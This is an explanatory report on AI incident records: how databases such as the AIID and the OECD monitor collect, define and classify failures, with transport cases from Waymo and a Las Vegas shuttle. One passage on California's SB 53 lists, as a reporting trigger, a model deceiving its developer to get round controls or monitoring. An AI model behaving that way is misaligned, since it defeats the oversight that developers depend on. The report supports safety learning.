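# Learning from recorded AI failures in transport, energy and the military before AI is used in new settings

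## What an AI incident record is and what it is meant to do

An AI incident record is the account that a public database, a regulator or an accident investigator keeps of an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a searchable public collection of such records, opened in November 2020 under the Partnership on AI, a body that technology companies fund and whose board they share with civil society groups. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) wrote that the database should answer one question, "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system". A company planning an AI system should be able to look up how similar systems have failed and change its plan.

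The argument for learning from recorded failures is that developers with good intentions still fail to imagine how a system will go wrong in the world, even though other people have often already seen the failure. In 2020 the AI field had no shared record of such cases, only lists that a few individuals kept on Google Docs and GitHub, so companies kept making the same mistakes. The Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which announced the launch of the AI Incident Database, lists transport and energy among the safety-critical fields where these failures put lives at risk.

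McGregor's examples show how he expected people to use the records. In one, a risk officer at a social network that is about to offer automatic translation searches for "translate" and finds that police arrested a man after his "good morning" was translated as "attack them". No technique of the time could rule out such an error, but the network could at least label the text as machine translation. In another, an engineer working on a self-driving car finds that a woman in China was shamed for jaywalking after a face-recognition system detected her picture on the side of a bus. The engineer's safety tests should then include pictures of people on vehicles.

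Each example assumes that someone searches the records in time, recognizes that the old case resembles the new plan, and has the authority to change the plan. McGregor thought a citable record would help with the last of these, because nobody could then proceed unaware of the harm. However, people could still proceed despite knowing about it. By 2024, when the collection held over 750 incidents, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) described the collection's goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur. That goal is harder than informing a deployer, because showing success requires a fall in repeat incidents.

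### The models: aviation, nuclear power and computer security

McGregor took aviation as his first model. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, keeps a database that users can filter by weather, aircraft, operator, severity and phase of flight, with a full account of each case. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in air travel deaths per passenger mile after 1970, and credits much of the improvement to recording and analysing failures. Training and safety equipment also improved over those decades, partly because of the records, so the fall does not show how much the records contributed on their own. It also does not show whether the same approach would work for AI.

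Accident investigation starts only after a crash. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly cleared the high ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines. On 1 December a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976 NASA, the US space agency, has run a confidential scheme for pilots and air traffic controllers to report their errors and close calls. Its analysts remove the names and circulate the warnings. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and the aviation regulator, which does have that power, gives those who report some protection from penalties.

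The nuclear power industry came to the same practice in a similar way. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, in September 1977, a relief valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the fault in time. The operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, never received the warning. In March 1979 a valve stuck open there too, the operators also cut back the water, and part of the core melted. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that year. It gathers events from every plant and works out what they mean for other plants. Unlike a public database, it also has inspectors who visit plants and check, among other things, whether they have acted on what was learned elsewhere. The industry calls this the sharing of operating experience.

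The AIID also draws on computer security. McGregor observed that flights resemble one another, whereas people can apply AI to anything, so a fixed list of categories like aviation's weather conditions and flight phases would not work for AI incidents. He therefore borrowed from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which gives every known software weakness a number that people in all industries can cite. The AIID likewise groups all reports on one event under a single number, including reports that disagree. Its entry on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes started with 18 reports, whose writers differed over how much to blame the technology and how much to blame people.

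### Incident, near miss and AI hazard

Collections of AI failures use different criteria for what to include. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which sets out the AIID's current rules, defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record public claims without judging them. An AI system is implicated if, without it, the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way. It need not be the main cause.

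*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. A clear example is a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm, such as a flaw in a car's vision system that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has yet repaired. Near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, count as AI hazards.

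On 7 January 2026, a robotaxi from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix and stopped as a train approached. The passenger got out, and the car continued along the tracks near another train. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541* (2026) covers the event, with no collision or injury reported. Under the OECD's definition, it is a near miss and therefore an AI hazard rather than an AI incident.

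This case arguably involved harm as the OECD defines it, since its list of harms includes disruption of critical infrastructure. MotorBiscuit, a motoring site, reported that northbound and southbound trains had to exchange passengers because the car was in the way. A short delay on a tram line seems a weak example of such disruption, but the definition sets no minimum. The passenger's fright might also count, since the OECD treats psychological harm as harm to health. However, the OECD's own monitor, which collects AI incidents and AI hazards from the news, applied the definition more narrowly in a similar case. *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) describes a robotaxi that narrowly missed a toddler in a crosswalk. The entry mentions distress but classes the event as an AI hazard because no actual harm occurred.

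Language models sort events in the OECD's monitor into AI incidents and AI hazards, but not consistently. *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (OECD, 2025) describes a Waymo car that ran a red light and took its passenger into a police standoff. The models classed this as an AI incident because of "direct harm or risk of harm", but the definition assigns risk of harm to AI hazards. A search for near misses in the monitor therefore needs to cover both labels.

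Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, the AIID counts an event as near harm only if an outside factor prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this rule, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not. In Phoenix, the outside factor was the train operators, who by MotorBiscuit's account noticed the car in time and stopped. The AIID also keeps a second tier of entries, called issues, for risks that have not yet produced an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced this tier.

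| What happened | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system played a part in actual harm | Incident | AI incident |
| Harm nearly followed, and something outside the system prevented it | Incident | AI hazard |
| The system's own safeguard contained the danger | Usually no incident | AI hazard, if harm was plausible |
| Someone found a weakness, and no event has followed | Issue | AI hazard, if harm is plausible |

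The third row matters to a safety engineer because a safeguard that only just worked is the kind of close call that aviation's confidential scheme exists to collect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI. The terms can also mislead readers from aviation, where a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", but an "accident" if it burns them. Aviation's "incident" is therefore closer to the OECD's "AI hazard" than to its "AI incident".

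One record can also cover several events, so a count of records can fall well short of the number of events. Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children, and there were 19 illegal passings in Texas according to one news headline in the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database has reports of passings in Texas and Atlanta under a single incident number. If the same system causes similar harm again for similar reasons, the database's editors call the repeat a variant and may group it under the first case to save labour.

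### The terms of safety engineering

Engineers used the word "hazard" long before the OECD did, and they use it more narrowly, to mean a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. A robotaxi moving past a school bus whose stop arm is out is in such a state whether or not a child steps into the road. Because the state can recur many times without injury, engineers try to remove it before anyone is hurt.

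Assurance means giving people justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a robotaxi, this would include driving it past stopped school buses in rain and low sun and having outsiders examine the results. A safety case uses the results as evidence in a structured argument that the system is safe enough for that use in stated conditions. One branch of the argument might start with the claim that the car stops for every loading school bus in Austin, move to the supporting claim that the tests covered the kinds of bus and street it will meet there, and end with the test results.

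An assurance gap is a claim that safety depended on but that nobody had made, tested or kept true. If the testers had only approached the bus from behind, the claim about oncoming buses would be a gap, even if every test had gone well. A claim can also stop being true after testing, for example when a software update changes how the car reads flashing lights.

In self-driving, the stated conditions are called the operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds, traffic and users for which a system is designed to work. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Koopman gives the example of a domain that includes local roads and sunny days but excludes highways and blizzards. He criticizes Waymo for treating stopped school buses as inside its domain while its cars were handling them incorrectly. He argues that Waymo should have moved them outside the domain until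 it had a better design, and kept its cars away from them as far as possible. Avoiding them is difficult on city streets, where a car can come across one unexpectedly, and Koopman insists that safety still has to be assured outside the domain.

People can also be the weak point. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, as when a grid operator trusts a program's forecast that no line will overload and ignores a meter showing that one already has. A safety case that relies on a person to catch the machine's errors needs evidence that the person will catch them.

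### Three kinds of new setting

A lesson is most useful where the system has not yet failed. A setting can be new in different ways, one of which is being in a different sector. McGregor's example applies a lesson from law enforcement to transport, after a camera system mistook a face on the side of a bus for a person. The fine and the public shaming don't apply in transport, but a camera system there may also mistake a picture of a person for a real one.

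Another kind of new setting is a new place, or new conditions in a familiar one. Waymo's expansion to Munich exposes its system to different road signs and driving habits. In Phoenix the city was familiar, but the stretch where the car drove onto train tracks was under construction, according to WMMO's *Waymo car drives on train tracks; passenger runs from vehicle*, a radio station's summary of reporting by the Phoenix broadcaster AZ Family.

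The third is a new kind of system doing a familiar job. A bank may have run a customer chatbot for years without trouble and then replace it with an AI agent, which carries out tasks in several steps and can, for example, change the credentials on an account. The bank and its customers haven't changed, but an error that used to produce a wrong sentence can now give a thief control of the account, and the chatbot's good record provides no evidence about that risk.

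### From an event to a prevented repeat

Using one failure to prevent the next takes eight steps. Somebody must notice the event and record it, and an editor or a program must label the record so that others can find it. An investigator then looks for the cause, and for the claim in the safety argument that should have ruled it out. Someone planning another system has to recognise that the same claim matters there, turn it into a requirement for what the system must or must not do, and check afterwards whether the requirement worked.

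Most work on AI incident reporting concerns the first half of the process. Sidhu and colleagues, for example, cover definitions, classification, monitoring, reporting and analysis. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) hope that organisations will learn from harm elsewhere in the world and prevent it from happening again, but their reporting framework for the OECD, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, offers no guidance on what to do after an incident.

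The school bus cases show why the last link needs as much care as the first. Waymo recalled the software in 2025, after its cars passed school buses in Texas. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that on 12 January 2026 another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding. This does not prove that the recall failed, since the cause may have been different, but someone has to go back to the fourth link to find out.

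## How failures are collected, and which are missed

An AI failure can enter a record in four ways: someone adds a news story about it to a database, a program finds the story in the news, a company reports the failure to an authority because the law requires it, or someone who was there reports it in confidence. Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on the first two, so they mostly contain failures that the press reported.

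A failure must be noticed before it can be recorded. Companies run automatic monitors on their systems, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI in cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. When a system harms many people slightly, the company's data may not show it, and the failure is then recorded only if those people complain.

### Databases that people edit

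Anyone can submit a case to the AIID, even anonymously, but they must include the web address of a published source. An engineer who saw a failure on the job therefore has to publish an account, or persuade a journalist to publish one, before the editors can accept the case. The editors check that the event is not already in the database and that at least one source supports the date, the system involved and the harm. They do not investigate the event themselves.

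Atherton and McGregor tell editors to prefer a court filing or a regulator's notice to a news story, as long as ordinary readers can follow it. The editors attach the text of the sources, name the developer, the operator and those harmed, and write a description of about 500 characters. That is long enough to explain what happened but rarely why, so an engineer looking for the cause has to search the sources, which may not give it.

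The other large edited collection is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), which started in 2019. *When Artificial Intelligence Fails* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago, 2023) describes how its contributors find cases through news alerts, newsletters and a public form, and how a managing editor approves each entry. A case needs coverage in a mainstream outlet such as Reuters or the *Financial Times*, and coverage in the technical press alone is not enough. This rule keeps out rumours, but it also excludes failures that only specialists write about. That is a real loss in fields like rail signalling or grid control, where general newspapers may not report faults that are important to engineers.

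Because press attention is uneven, Atherton and McGregor also expect the AIID to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language stories, and to underrepresent harm inside private organisations. They warn that a lack of records for a country or sector is not evidence that it has had no incidents.

The collection also depends on what its editors search for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. He had noticed reports of faked media around the country's election, then searched older local news and found cases that the foreign press had ignored. In the previous three months, when the database added 109 incidents, Atherton had run similar searches in other Balkan and southeastern European media. The Kosovo cluster is therefore weak evidence of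 how often AI causes harm there compared with elsewhere, but it suggests that many incidents are missing for countries whose newspapers nobody has searched.

Cases can also enter the database late. The same batch of 148 includes a February 2025 collision in which a San Francisco cyclist was hurt and two Waymo robotaxis allegedly played a part, and a June 2025 accident in which an unmanned US Navy vessel capsized its support boat after receiving an inadvertent command. Someone planning a robotaxi service or an unmanned ferry in April 2026 would have found neither case among the database's incidents.

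### A program that reads the news

Automation shortens the delay. The OECD's monitor takes its material from Event Registry, a company that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, in its version of September 2025, sets out what happens next:

1. About 1,000 clusters a day touch on AI. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to incidents, and a larger one sorts the rest into AI incidents, AI hazards and unrelated events.
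2. The models then classify each article in a cluster separately, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe an AI hazard, the whole event becomes an AI hazard, even if the first pass called it an AI incident.
3. Another model writes a title and a summary from three of the articles, and fills in details such as the country, the industry and the type of harm.
4. The program compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a model decides whether they describe the same event.

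The OECD does not verify the articles, and its program adds them to an event for only four days, so better information that arrives later may not replace the first reports. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. In transport, explanations usually take much longer than four days. The NTSB's preliminary account of the school bus passing in Austin, for example, could not have appeared in that time. Any news coverage of it would probably have become a new entry, while the original kept the summary written in the first week. A person who found only the first entry would learn that a car had passed a bus, but not why.

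The monitor also includes many entries that an engineer would not call events. Those for 10 November 2026 include a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that the country may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a US ban on Chinese data-centre components. The models labelled both as AI hazards because they could plausibly lead to harm. Anyone using the monitor to plan a tram control system has to filter out such entries.

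The number of entries in the monitor can rise or fall with what editors and readers care about that month, so a theme that loses coverage has not necessarily become safer. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the entries into 14 themes and found that some took a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went.

### Why the totals cannot be added together

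Rodrigues and colleagues counted 583 incidents in the AIID and almost 1,200 entries in AIAAIC as of November 2023. AIAAIC's total is larger partly because its entries can also describe an AI system, a public concern about one, or a faulty dataset, whereas the AIID listed a further 215 issues separately.

More recent figures are even harder to compare. On 21 September 2026, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was 1697, and the highest report number was 7977. These are labels rather than totals, because the editors sometimes merge duplicate records and retire a number. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 entries in November 2026. The Austrian newspaper Heute reported that a company in Düsseldorf opened a merged register, ai-incidents.eu, in October, with 25,824 records from seven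 collections, including the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database.

| Collection | Latest size found | Date | What one record stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident numbers up to 1697 | 21 September 2026 | An event or linked series of events, with one or more reports |
| AIAAIC | Almost 1,200 entries | November 2023 | An incident, an issue, a system or a dataset |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 entries | 10 November 2026 | One or more clusters of news articles about an AI incident or AI hazard |
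| ai-incidents.eu | 25,824 records | October 2026 | A record copied from another collection |

The OECD's monitor grows much faster than the AIID. It held about 17,991 entries when its newest was dated 29 September 2026, and it gained roughly 22 a day over the following six weeks. At that pace, it adds about as many entries in a week as the AIID added from May to July. The monitor grows faster because it has looser criteria, draws on more news coverage, and its program enters some events twice. Nobody has worked out how much each of these contributes.

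If a robotaxi crash made the news and a lawsuit followed three months later, the AIID would file both stories under one incident number. The OECD's program might create one entry for the crash and another for the lawsuit, and a register that copied from both collections would then hold three records of one crash. Heute likewise notes that several of the 25,824 records may describe the same event. The merged register links every record to its original source and distinguishes a vendor's account from an independent investigation, which makes it more useful for finding cases than for counting them.

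Even a clean count would not give a rate, since none of these collections records how much people used the systems.

### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty to report can reveal failures that the press never covered, because the company has to disclose them itself. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act creates such a duty for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management. The duty applies to a "serious incident", which the Act, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, defines as an event or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and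 15 days to report anything else.

*The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates. Even after that, it will leave gaps in the fields where lessons are most needed, because the Act does not cover military systems, and cars, trains and aircraft come mainly under their own safety laws.

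Article 73 would not require a report of a near miss either, such as when a controller steps in just before an AI system that helps to balance a power grid causes a blackout. If the blackout happened but the power was back by evening, lawyers could argue over whether the disruption was "irreversible".

California's SB 53 applies to the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four triggers:

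- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

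The last trigger does not require harm, so California does collect reports of one narrow kind of close call. The public will see little of this information because the law exempts the reports from public records requests, though the state must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopted California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report. Neither state's law would normally cover a robotaxi crash, but a separate federal order covers crashes of automated cars. A programme proposed for the Pentagon would cover military AI.

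Members of Congress introduced H.R. 9333 in June 2026. A week later, McGregor (2026) wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the bill would define the whole range of terms, from vulnerabilities and hazards to accidents and catastrophes, and open a path to federal incident reporting, starting with voluntary steps. He expected a difficult political argument over the terms and thresholds.

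### What the forms ask

The European Commission's draft reporting form asks for serial numbers, software versions, what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for a final report. An authority can use those answers to find other copies of a faulty product. The answers are less useful to someone building a different product, who needs to know the conditions in which the system failed and what people were relying on it to do.

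The OECD's common reporting framework comes closer to meeting that need. Sidhu and colleagues note that it includes questions about how the system was being used, how autonomously it acted, whether it interacted with other systems, and whether people relied on it too much, misused it or made mistakes. It also covers everyone affected, while the Commission's form concentrates on users. However, this makes the form longer, and a company with 48 hours to report may not know most of the answers. Having companies file a short report first and a full one later would ease this problem, if the authority insisted on the full report.

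The framework has 29 criteria and is not binding, but McGregor credits it with prompting work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and ISO, an international one. The OECD's monitor already uses some of the framework's criteria as labels. In September 2025, the OECD was still developing a way for people to submit cases directly under the framework, so that the monitor would no longer depend on news.

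### Why companies do not share

The laws cover only the worst cases, so the reporting of other failures depends on companies volunteering what they know. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared network of incident databases. Eight years after he began the AI Incident Database (AIID), he concedes that this has not happened and blames the law of damages.

He argues that a more honest and detailed incident file is more useful both to engineers and to people suing the company. To win damages, a person has to show that they suffered harm. A good file records the harm, its cause and what the company knew, and in a US lawsuit the other side can demand to see it. This legal risk has grown because courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and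 about 2,000 similar suits were pending.

Companies therefore keep much of the same information under safer names, such as complaints, bug reports and model flaws. McGregor advises them to also collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn each one into an engineering requirement without adding to the company's liability. This could work well inside one company. After an incident involving a school bus, for example, its engineers might be told that the car must recognise an extended stop arm from every direction, but competitors with the same weakness would not be told.

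McGregor bases his argument on incentives and his experience advising governments and researchers, not on a survey of companies. Embarrassment, trade secrets and the cost of paperwork could also explain why companies don't report failures, and if those are the main reasons, legal protection alone will not solve the problem. US law already keeps the NTSB's findings on the cause of an accident out of damages suits, and a legislature could address the liability problem by giving AI incident reports similar protection.

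### Reports in confidence

NASA's confidential scheme in aviation avoids the problem, and its analysts can telephone a reporter with questions before they delete the name. An AIID editor who receives an anonymous tip may have nobody to call back. But NASA does not verify most of the confidential reports it receives, and because people choose whether to report, the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of events.

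Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and dams. They found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching safety lessons and holding people accountable, because the prospect of a fine discourages reports from the people who could teach the most. They propose separate systems for the two purposes. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary schemes, each for a different group, such as pilots, dispatchers or technicians.

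Collecting reports through several channels also catches more failures. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US are reported to the regulator. Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources. AI incidents will be harder to cover this well because they can be harder to recognise than a bird strike. A driver delayed for ten minutes by a faulty traffic system, for example, may never suspect that AI was involved.

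AI has no scheme comparable to NASA's. The new merged register has a form for confidential reports, but the company behind it develops AI products for businesses and can't protect employees who use the form from their employer or a regulator. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of Carnegie Mellon University slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, proposes a channel that removes reporters' identities. It also proposes a compulsory federal repository whose cases investigators could examine.

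### Security first, or every channel at once

McGregor wants governments to begin with AI security incidents, in which an attacker exploits or misuses a system. Governments have run vulnerability databases for decades, and companies broadly accept them as useful to everyone. Powerful companies would fight a register of harms, however, because it would give material to people suing them. McGregor says governments should label the collection as security data, so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI harm, and broaden it once they have the staff and experience.

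Starting with hacking incidents is probably easiest, but it would take a long time to help transport. The robotaxi on the tram tracks in Phoenix had not been hacked, and neither had the cars that passed school buses. A government that recorded only hacking incidents would miss all of these failures.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes three reporting channels under one national standard. Companies would have to report certain incidents, professionals could report others voluntarily, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could report what they saw. An independent board would investigate the significant cases. The paper draws its evidence from other sectors, including US healthcare, where reliance on voluntary reports led to missing incidents and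 data that could not be compared. In cybersecurity, the government moved from voluntary standards to mandates in selected fields. Transport already had investigation boards whose findings were used in safety rules.

The comparison supports their claim that each channel misses something. A legal duty to report covers only incidents that meet its threshold, volunteers leave gaps, and the public cannot report what happens inside a control room. However, two of the three channels rely on people inside companies to record harm, and McGregor's objection applies to both. Wei and Heim's advice to separate learning from punishment would answer part of that objection, provided that courts could not obtain the reports made for learning.

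The remaining disagreement is mostly about what legislators will accept. Since Dixon and Frase wrote, California and New York have both passed laws that require reporting, so compulsory reporting is politically possible in the US, at least for a small group of developers and for extreme events. But neither those laws nor McGregor's first step would add a close call on a power grid to a public record of AI incidents if it involved no attacker, injury or newspaper story.

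## How incidents are classified

Editors, researchers and language models label each incident in a database using a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories. Without reading more than a thousand entries, an engineer can then find, for example, the cases in which a person failed to take over from a machine. Most taxonomies classify incidents by either the harm or its cause. If a robotaxi hits a cyclist, the harm is the same whether its camera missed the cyclist or a remote operator gave it a wrong instruction, but the two cases need different remedies.

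Having several taxonomies can be an advantage. Sidhu and colleagues point out that governments must eventually reconcile conflicting definitions of an incident, because those definitions determine legal duties, but that a database can attach several sets of labels to one case. The AIID does so on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

### What harm occurred

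CSET's harm framework, which the AIID lists as CSETv1, separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm requires an observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly and often depends on a society's norms, as with the public shaming of the woman wrongly accused of jaywalking. Annotators also record whether the harm has happened or could still happen, and assign it a category, such as physical health or safety, financial loss or human rights violations.

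Under the framework, an event counts as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) calls the events between a system's deployment and the harmful outcome the "chain of harm".

The domain taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has seven domains, which its developers divide into 24 subdomains:

1. discrimination and toxicity
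2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

MIT's researchers designed these categories for risks, and others later used them for incidents. Sidhu and colleagues classify the result as a harm taxonomy, but some of the domains describe causes. For example, subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", could apply both to a car that dents a gatepost and to one that kills a pedestrian.

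The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the AIID's cases with MIT's taxonomies and adds a severity scale. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 kinds of harm, ten of them based on CSET's, and has five severity levels for each, from negligible to catastrophic. "Negligible" also covers cases with no reported harm of that kind, so the rating alone does not distinguish a very minor harm from no reported harm.

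### Why it happened

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is the most technical of the cause taxonomies. An annotator records what the system was for (such as face recognition), what technology it used (such as a particular type of neural network) and what technical fault led to the incident. One such fault is distributional bias, which can arise when the training data does not represent the people or scenes that the system is later used on.

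News stories rarely include all of this, so the annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential". If a report says that a car was driving itself, the annotator marks the goal as "known". If the report says only that the car failed to brake for a pedestrian at night, an expert might enter poor performance in low light as a "potential" fault. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, annotators also keep the relevant passage from the source and their reasons for the label. Later reviewers can then change "potential" to "known", or the reverse, without starting again.

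GMF is poorly suited to incidents in which nothing technical failed, such as a convincing deepfake made by a program that worked as intended. Its technology labels may also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a taxonomy of methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories would solve that problem but make old and new records harder to compare.

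MIT's causal taxonomy is simpler, with three fields: whether a human or an AI system was the main cause, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. An annotator can fill these in from a short news story, but the label "human" could mean a careless driver, an inattentive supervisor or a manager who wrote a bad procedure.

Hoffmann studied more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and identified six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does not suit its setting.

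One of her examples of failed oversight is a test of English for UK visa applicants. Voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspected cheating. That rate should have alerted the reviewers to a fault, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid. Her examples of integration harm include a gunfire detector in Chicago. Its alerts sent police out about 70 times a day, and they then took longer to reach people who had called for help.

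Hoffmann checked the categories against a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them to AI failures. In 48 others, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm, because the reports did not identify the system. Since the AIID depends on news coverage, the sample cannot show how common each mechanism is in the world.

### Fields for critical infrastructure

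These general taxonomies do not capture well some details that a power company may need, such as which part of a network failed and how many people lost service. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes a schema, or list of fields that every record should contain. It has 30 fields, including four for submission details that the public would not see.

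By their comparison, the AIID and AIAAIC both lack six of the fields: the software version, the severity, the cause, and harm to property, to mental health and to human rights. The AIID also lacks fields for the sector and the system's purpose. However, they compared only the databases' basic fields. CSET's labels include the sector, and GMF's include the purpose and the technical cause, but only some incidents have these labels.

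Agarwal and Nene also give categories for incidents in telecoms and energy. The affected system might be a control centre, a data link or a smart meter. Severity has four levels, from brief slowdowns to nationwide outages. The causes are misconfigured AI, missed maintenance warnings, security weaknesses and "human-related AI errors".

An energy company could use these categories to find, for example, all severe failures that began with a missed maintenance warning. They would be less useful for a railway, because the examples of severity all concern lost or degraded service. A signal fault that lasts one minute and kills a driver does not clearly belong to any level. The cause categories are also broad. "Human-related AI errors" covers both design flaws and lapses in oversight, which call for different remedies.

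### One collision, labelled twice

On 8 November 2017, a driverless shuttle began carrying passengers around a short loop in downtown Las Vegas. The French company Navya built it, and the public transport company Keolis operated it. Within two hours, a lorry reversing into an alley bumped into the shuttle, but nobody was hurt.

Press reports mostly blamed the lorry driver, who received a police ticket. Fortune (2017) quoted city officials, who said the shuttle "did what it was supposed to do" because it had detected the lorry and stopped. Digital Trends, which had a reporter on board, also attributed the collision to human error. A passenger quoted in Inverse's *Self-Driving Bus Crashed in Vegas in Its First Hour* (2017) complained that the shuttle "just stayed still" as the lorry came towards it.

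Incident 23 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), *Las Vegas Self-Driving Bus Involved in Accident*, has labels from CSETv0, an earlier CSET taxonomy, and machine-applied labels from MIT's two taxonomies. All 23 reports in the entry come from news outlets.

The NTSB published its findings 20 months after the collision. The agency would not normally investigate a minor collision, but made an exception because the vehicle was highly automated, according to an NTSB official quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Releases Results of Investigation Into Collision* (2019). For most small incidents, annotators will never have more than press reports.

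According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada*, the shuttle detected the lorry at 45 metres, began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about 3 metres away, as its program required. An attendant on board pressed the emergency stop just before the shuttle came to rest, then the attendant and passengers waved at the lorry driver. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's front tyre hit it. The driver had seen the shuttle approaching but assumed it would stop at a "reasonable" distance, and had been watching a pedestrian in the alley.

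The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals. The attendant could drive it or sound its horn only with a hand-held controller, which was in a closed storage space at one end of the cabin. The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the driver reversed and expected the shuttle to leave him enough room. It also found that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control, and that this contributed.

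The table compares the labels that the two sets of evidence support. An asterisk marks a label that the AIID displays, and the other labels follow from each taxonomy's definitions.

| Field | From press reports | From the NTSB's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (CSET) | Tangible: minor property damage | No change |
| Type of problem (CSETv0) | Robustness* | Assurance |
| Autonomy (CSETv0) | High* | Medium |
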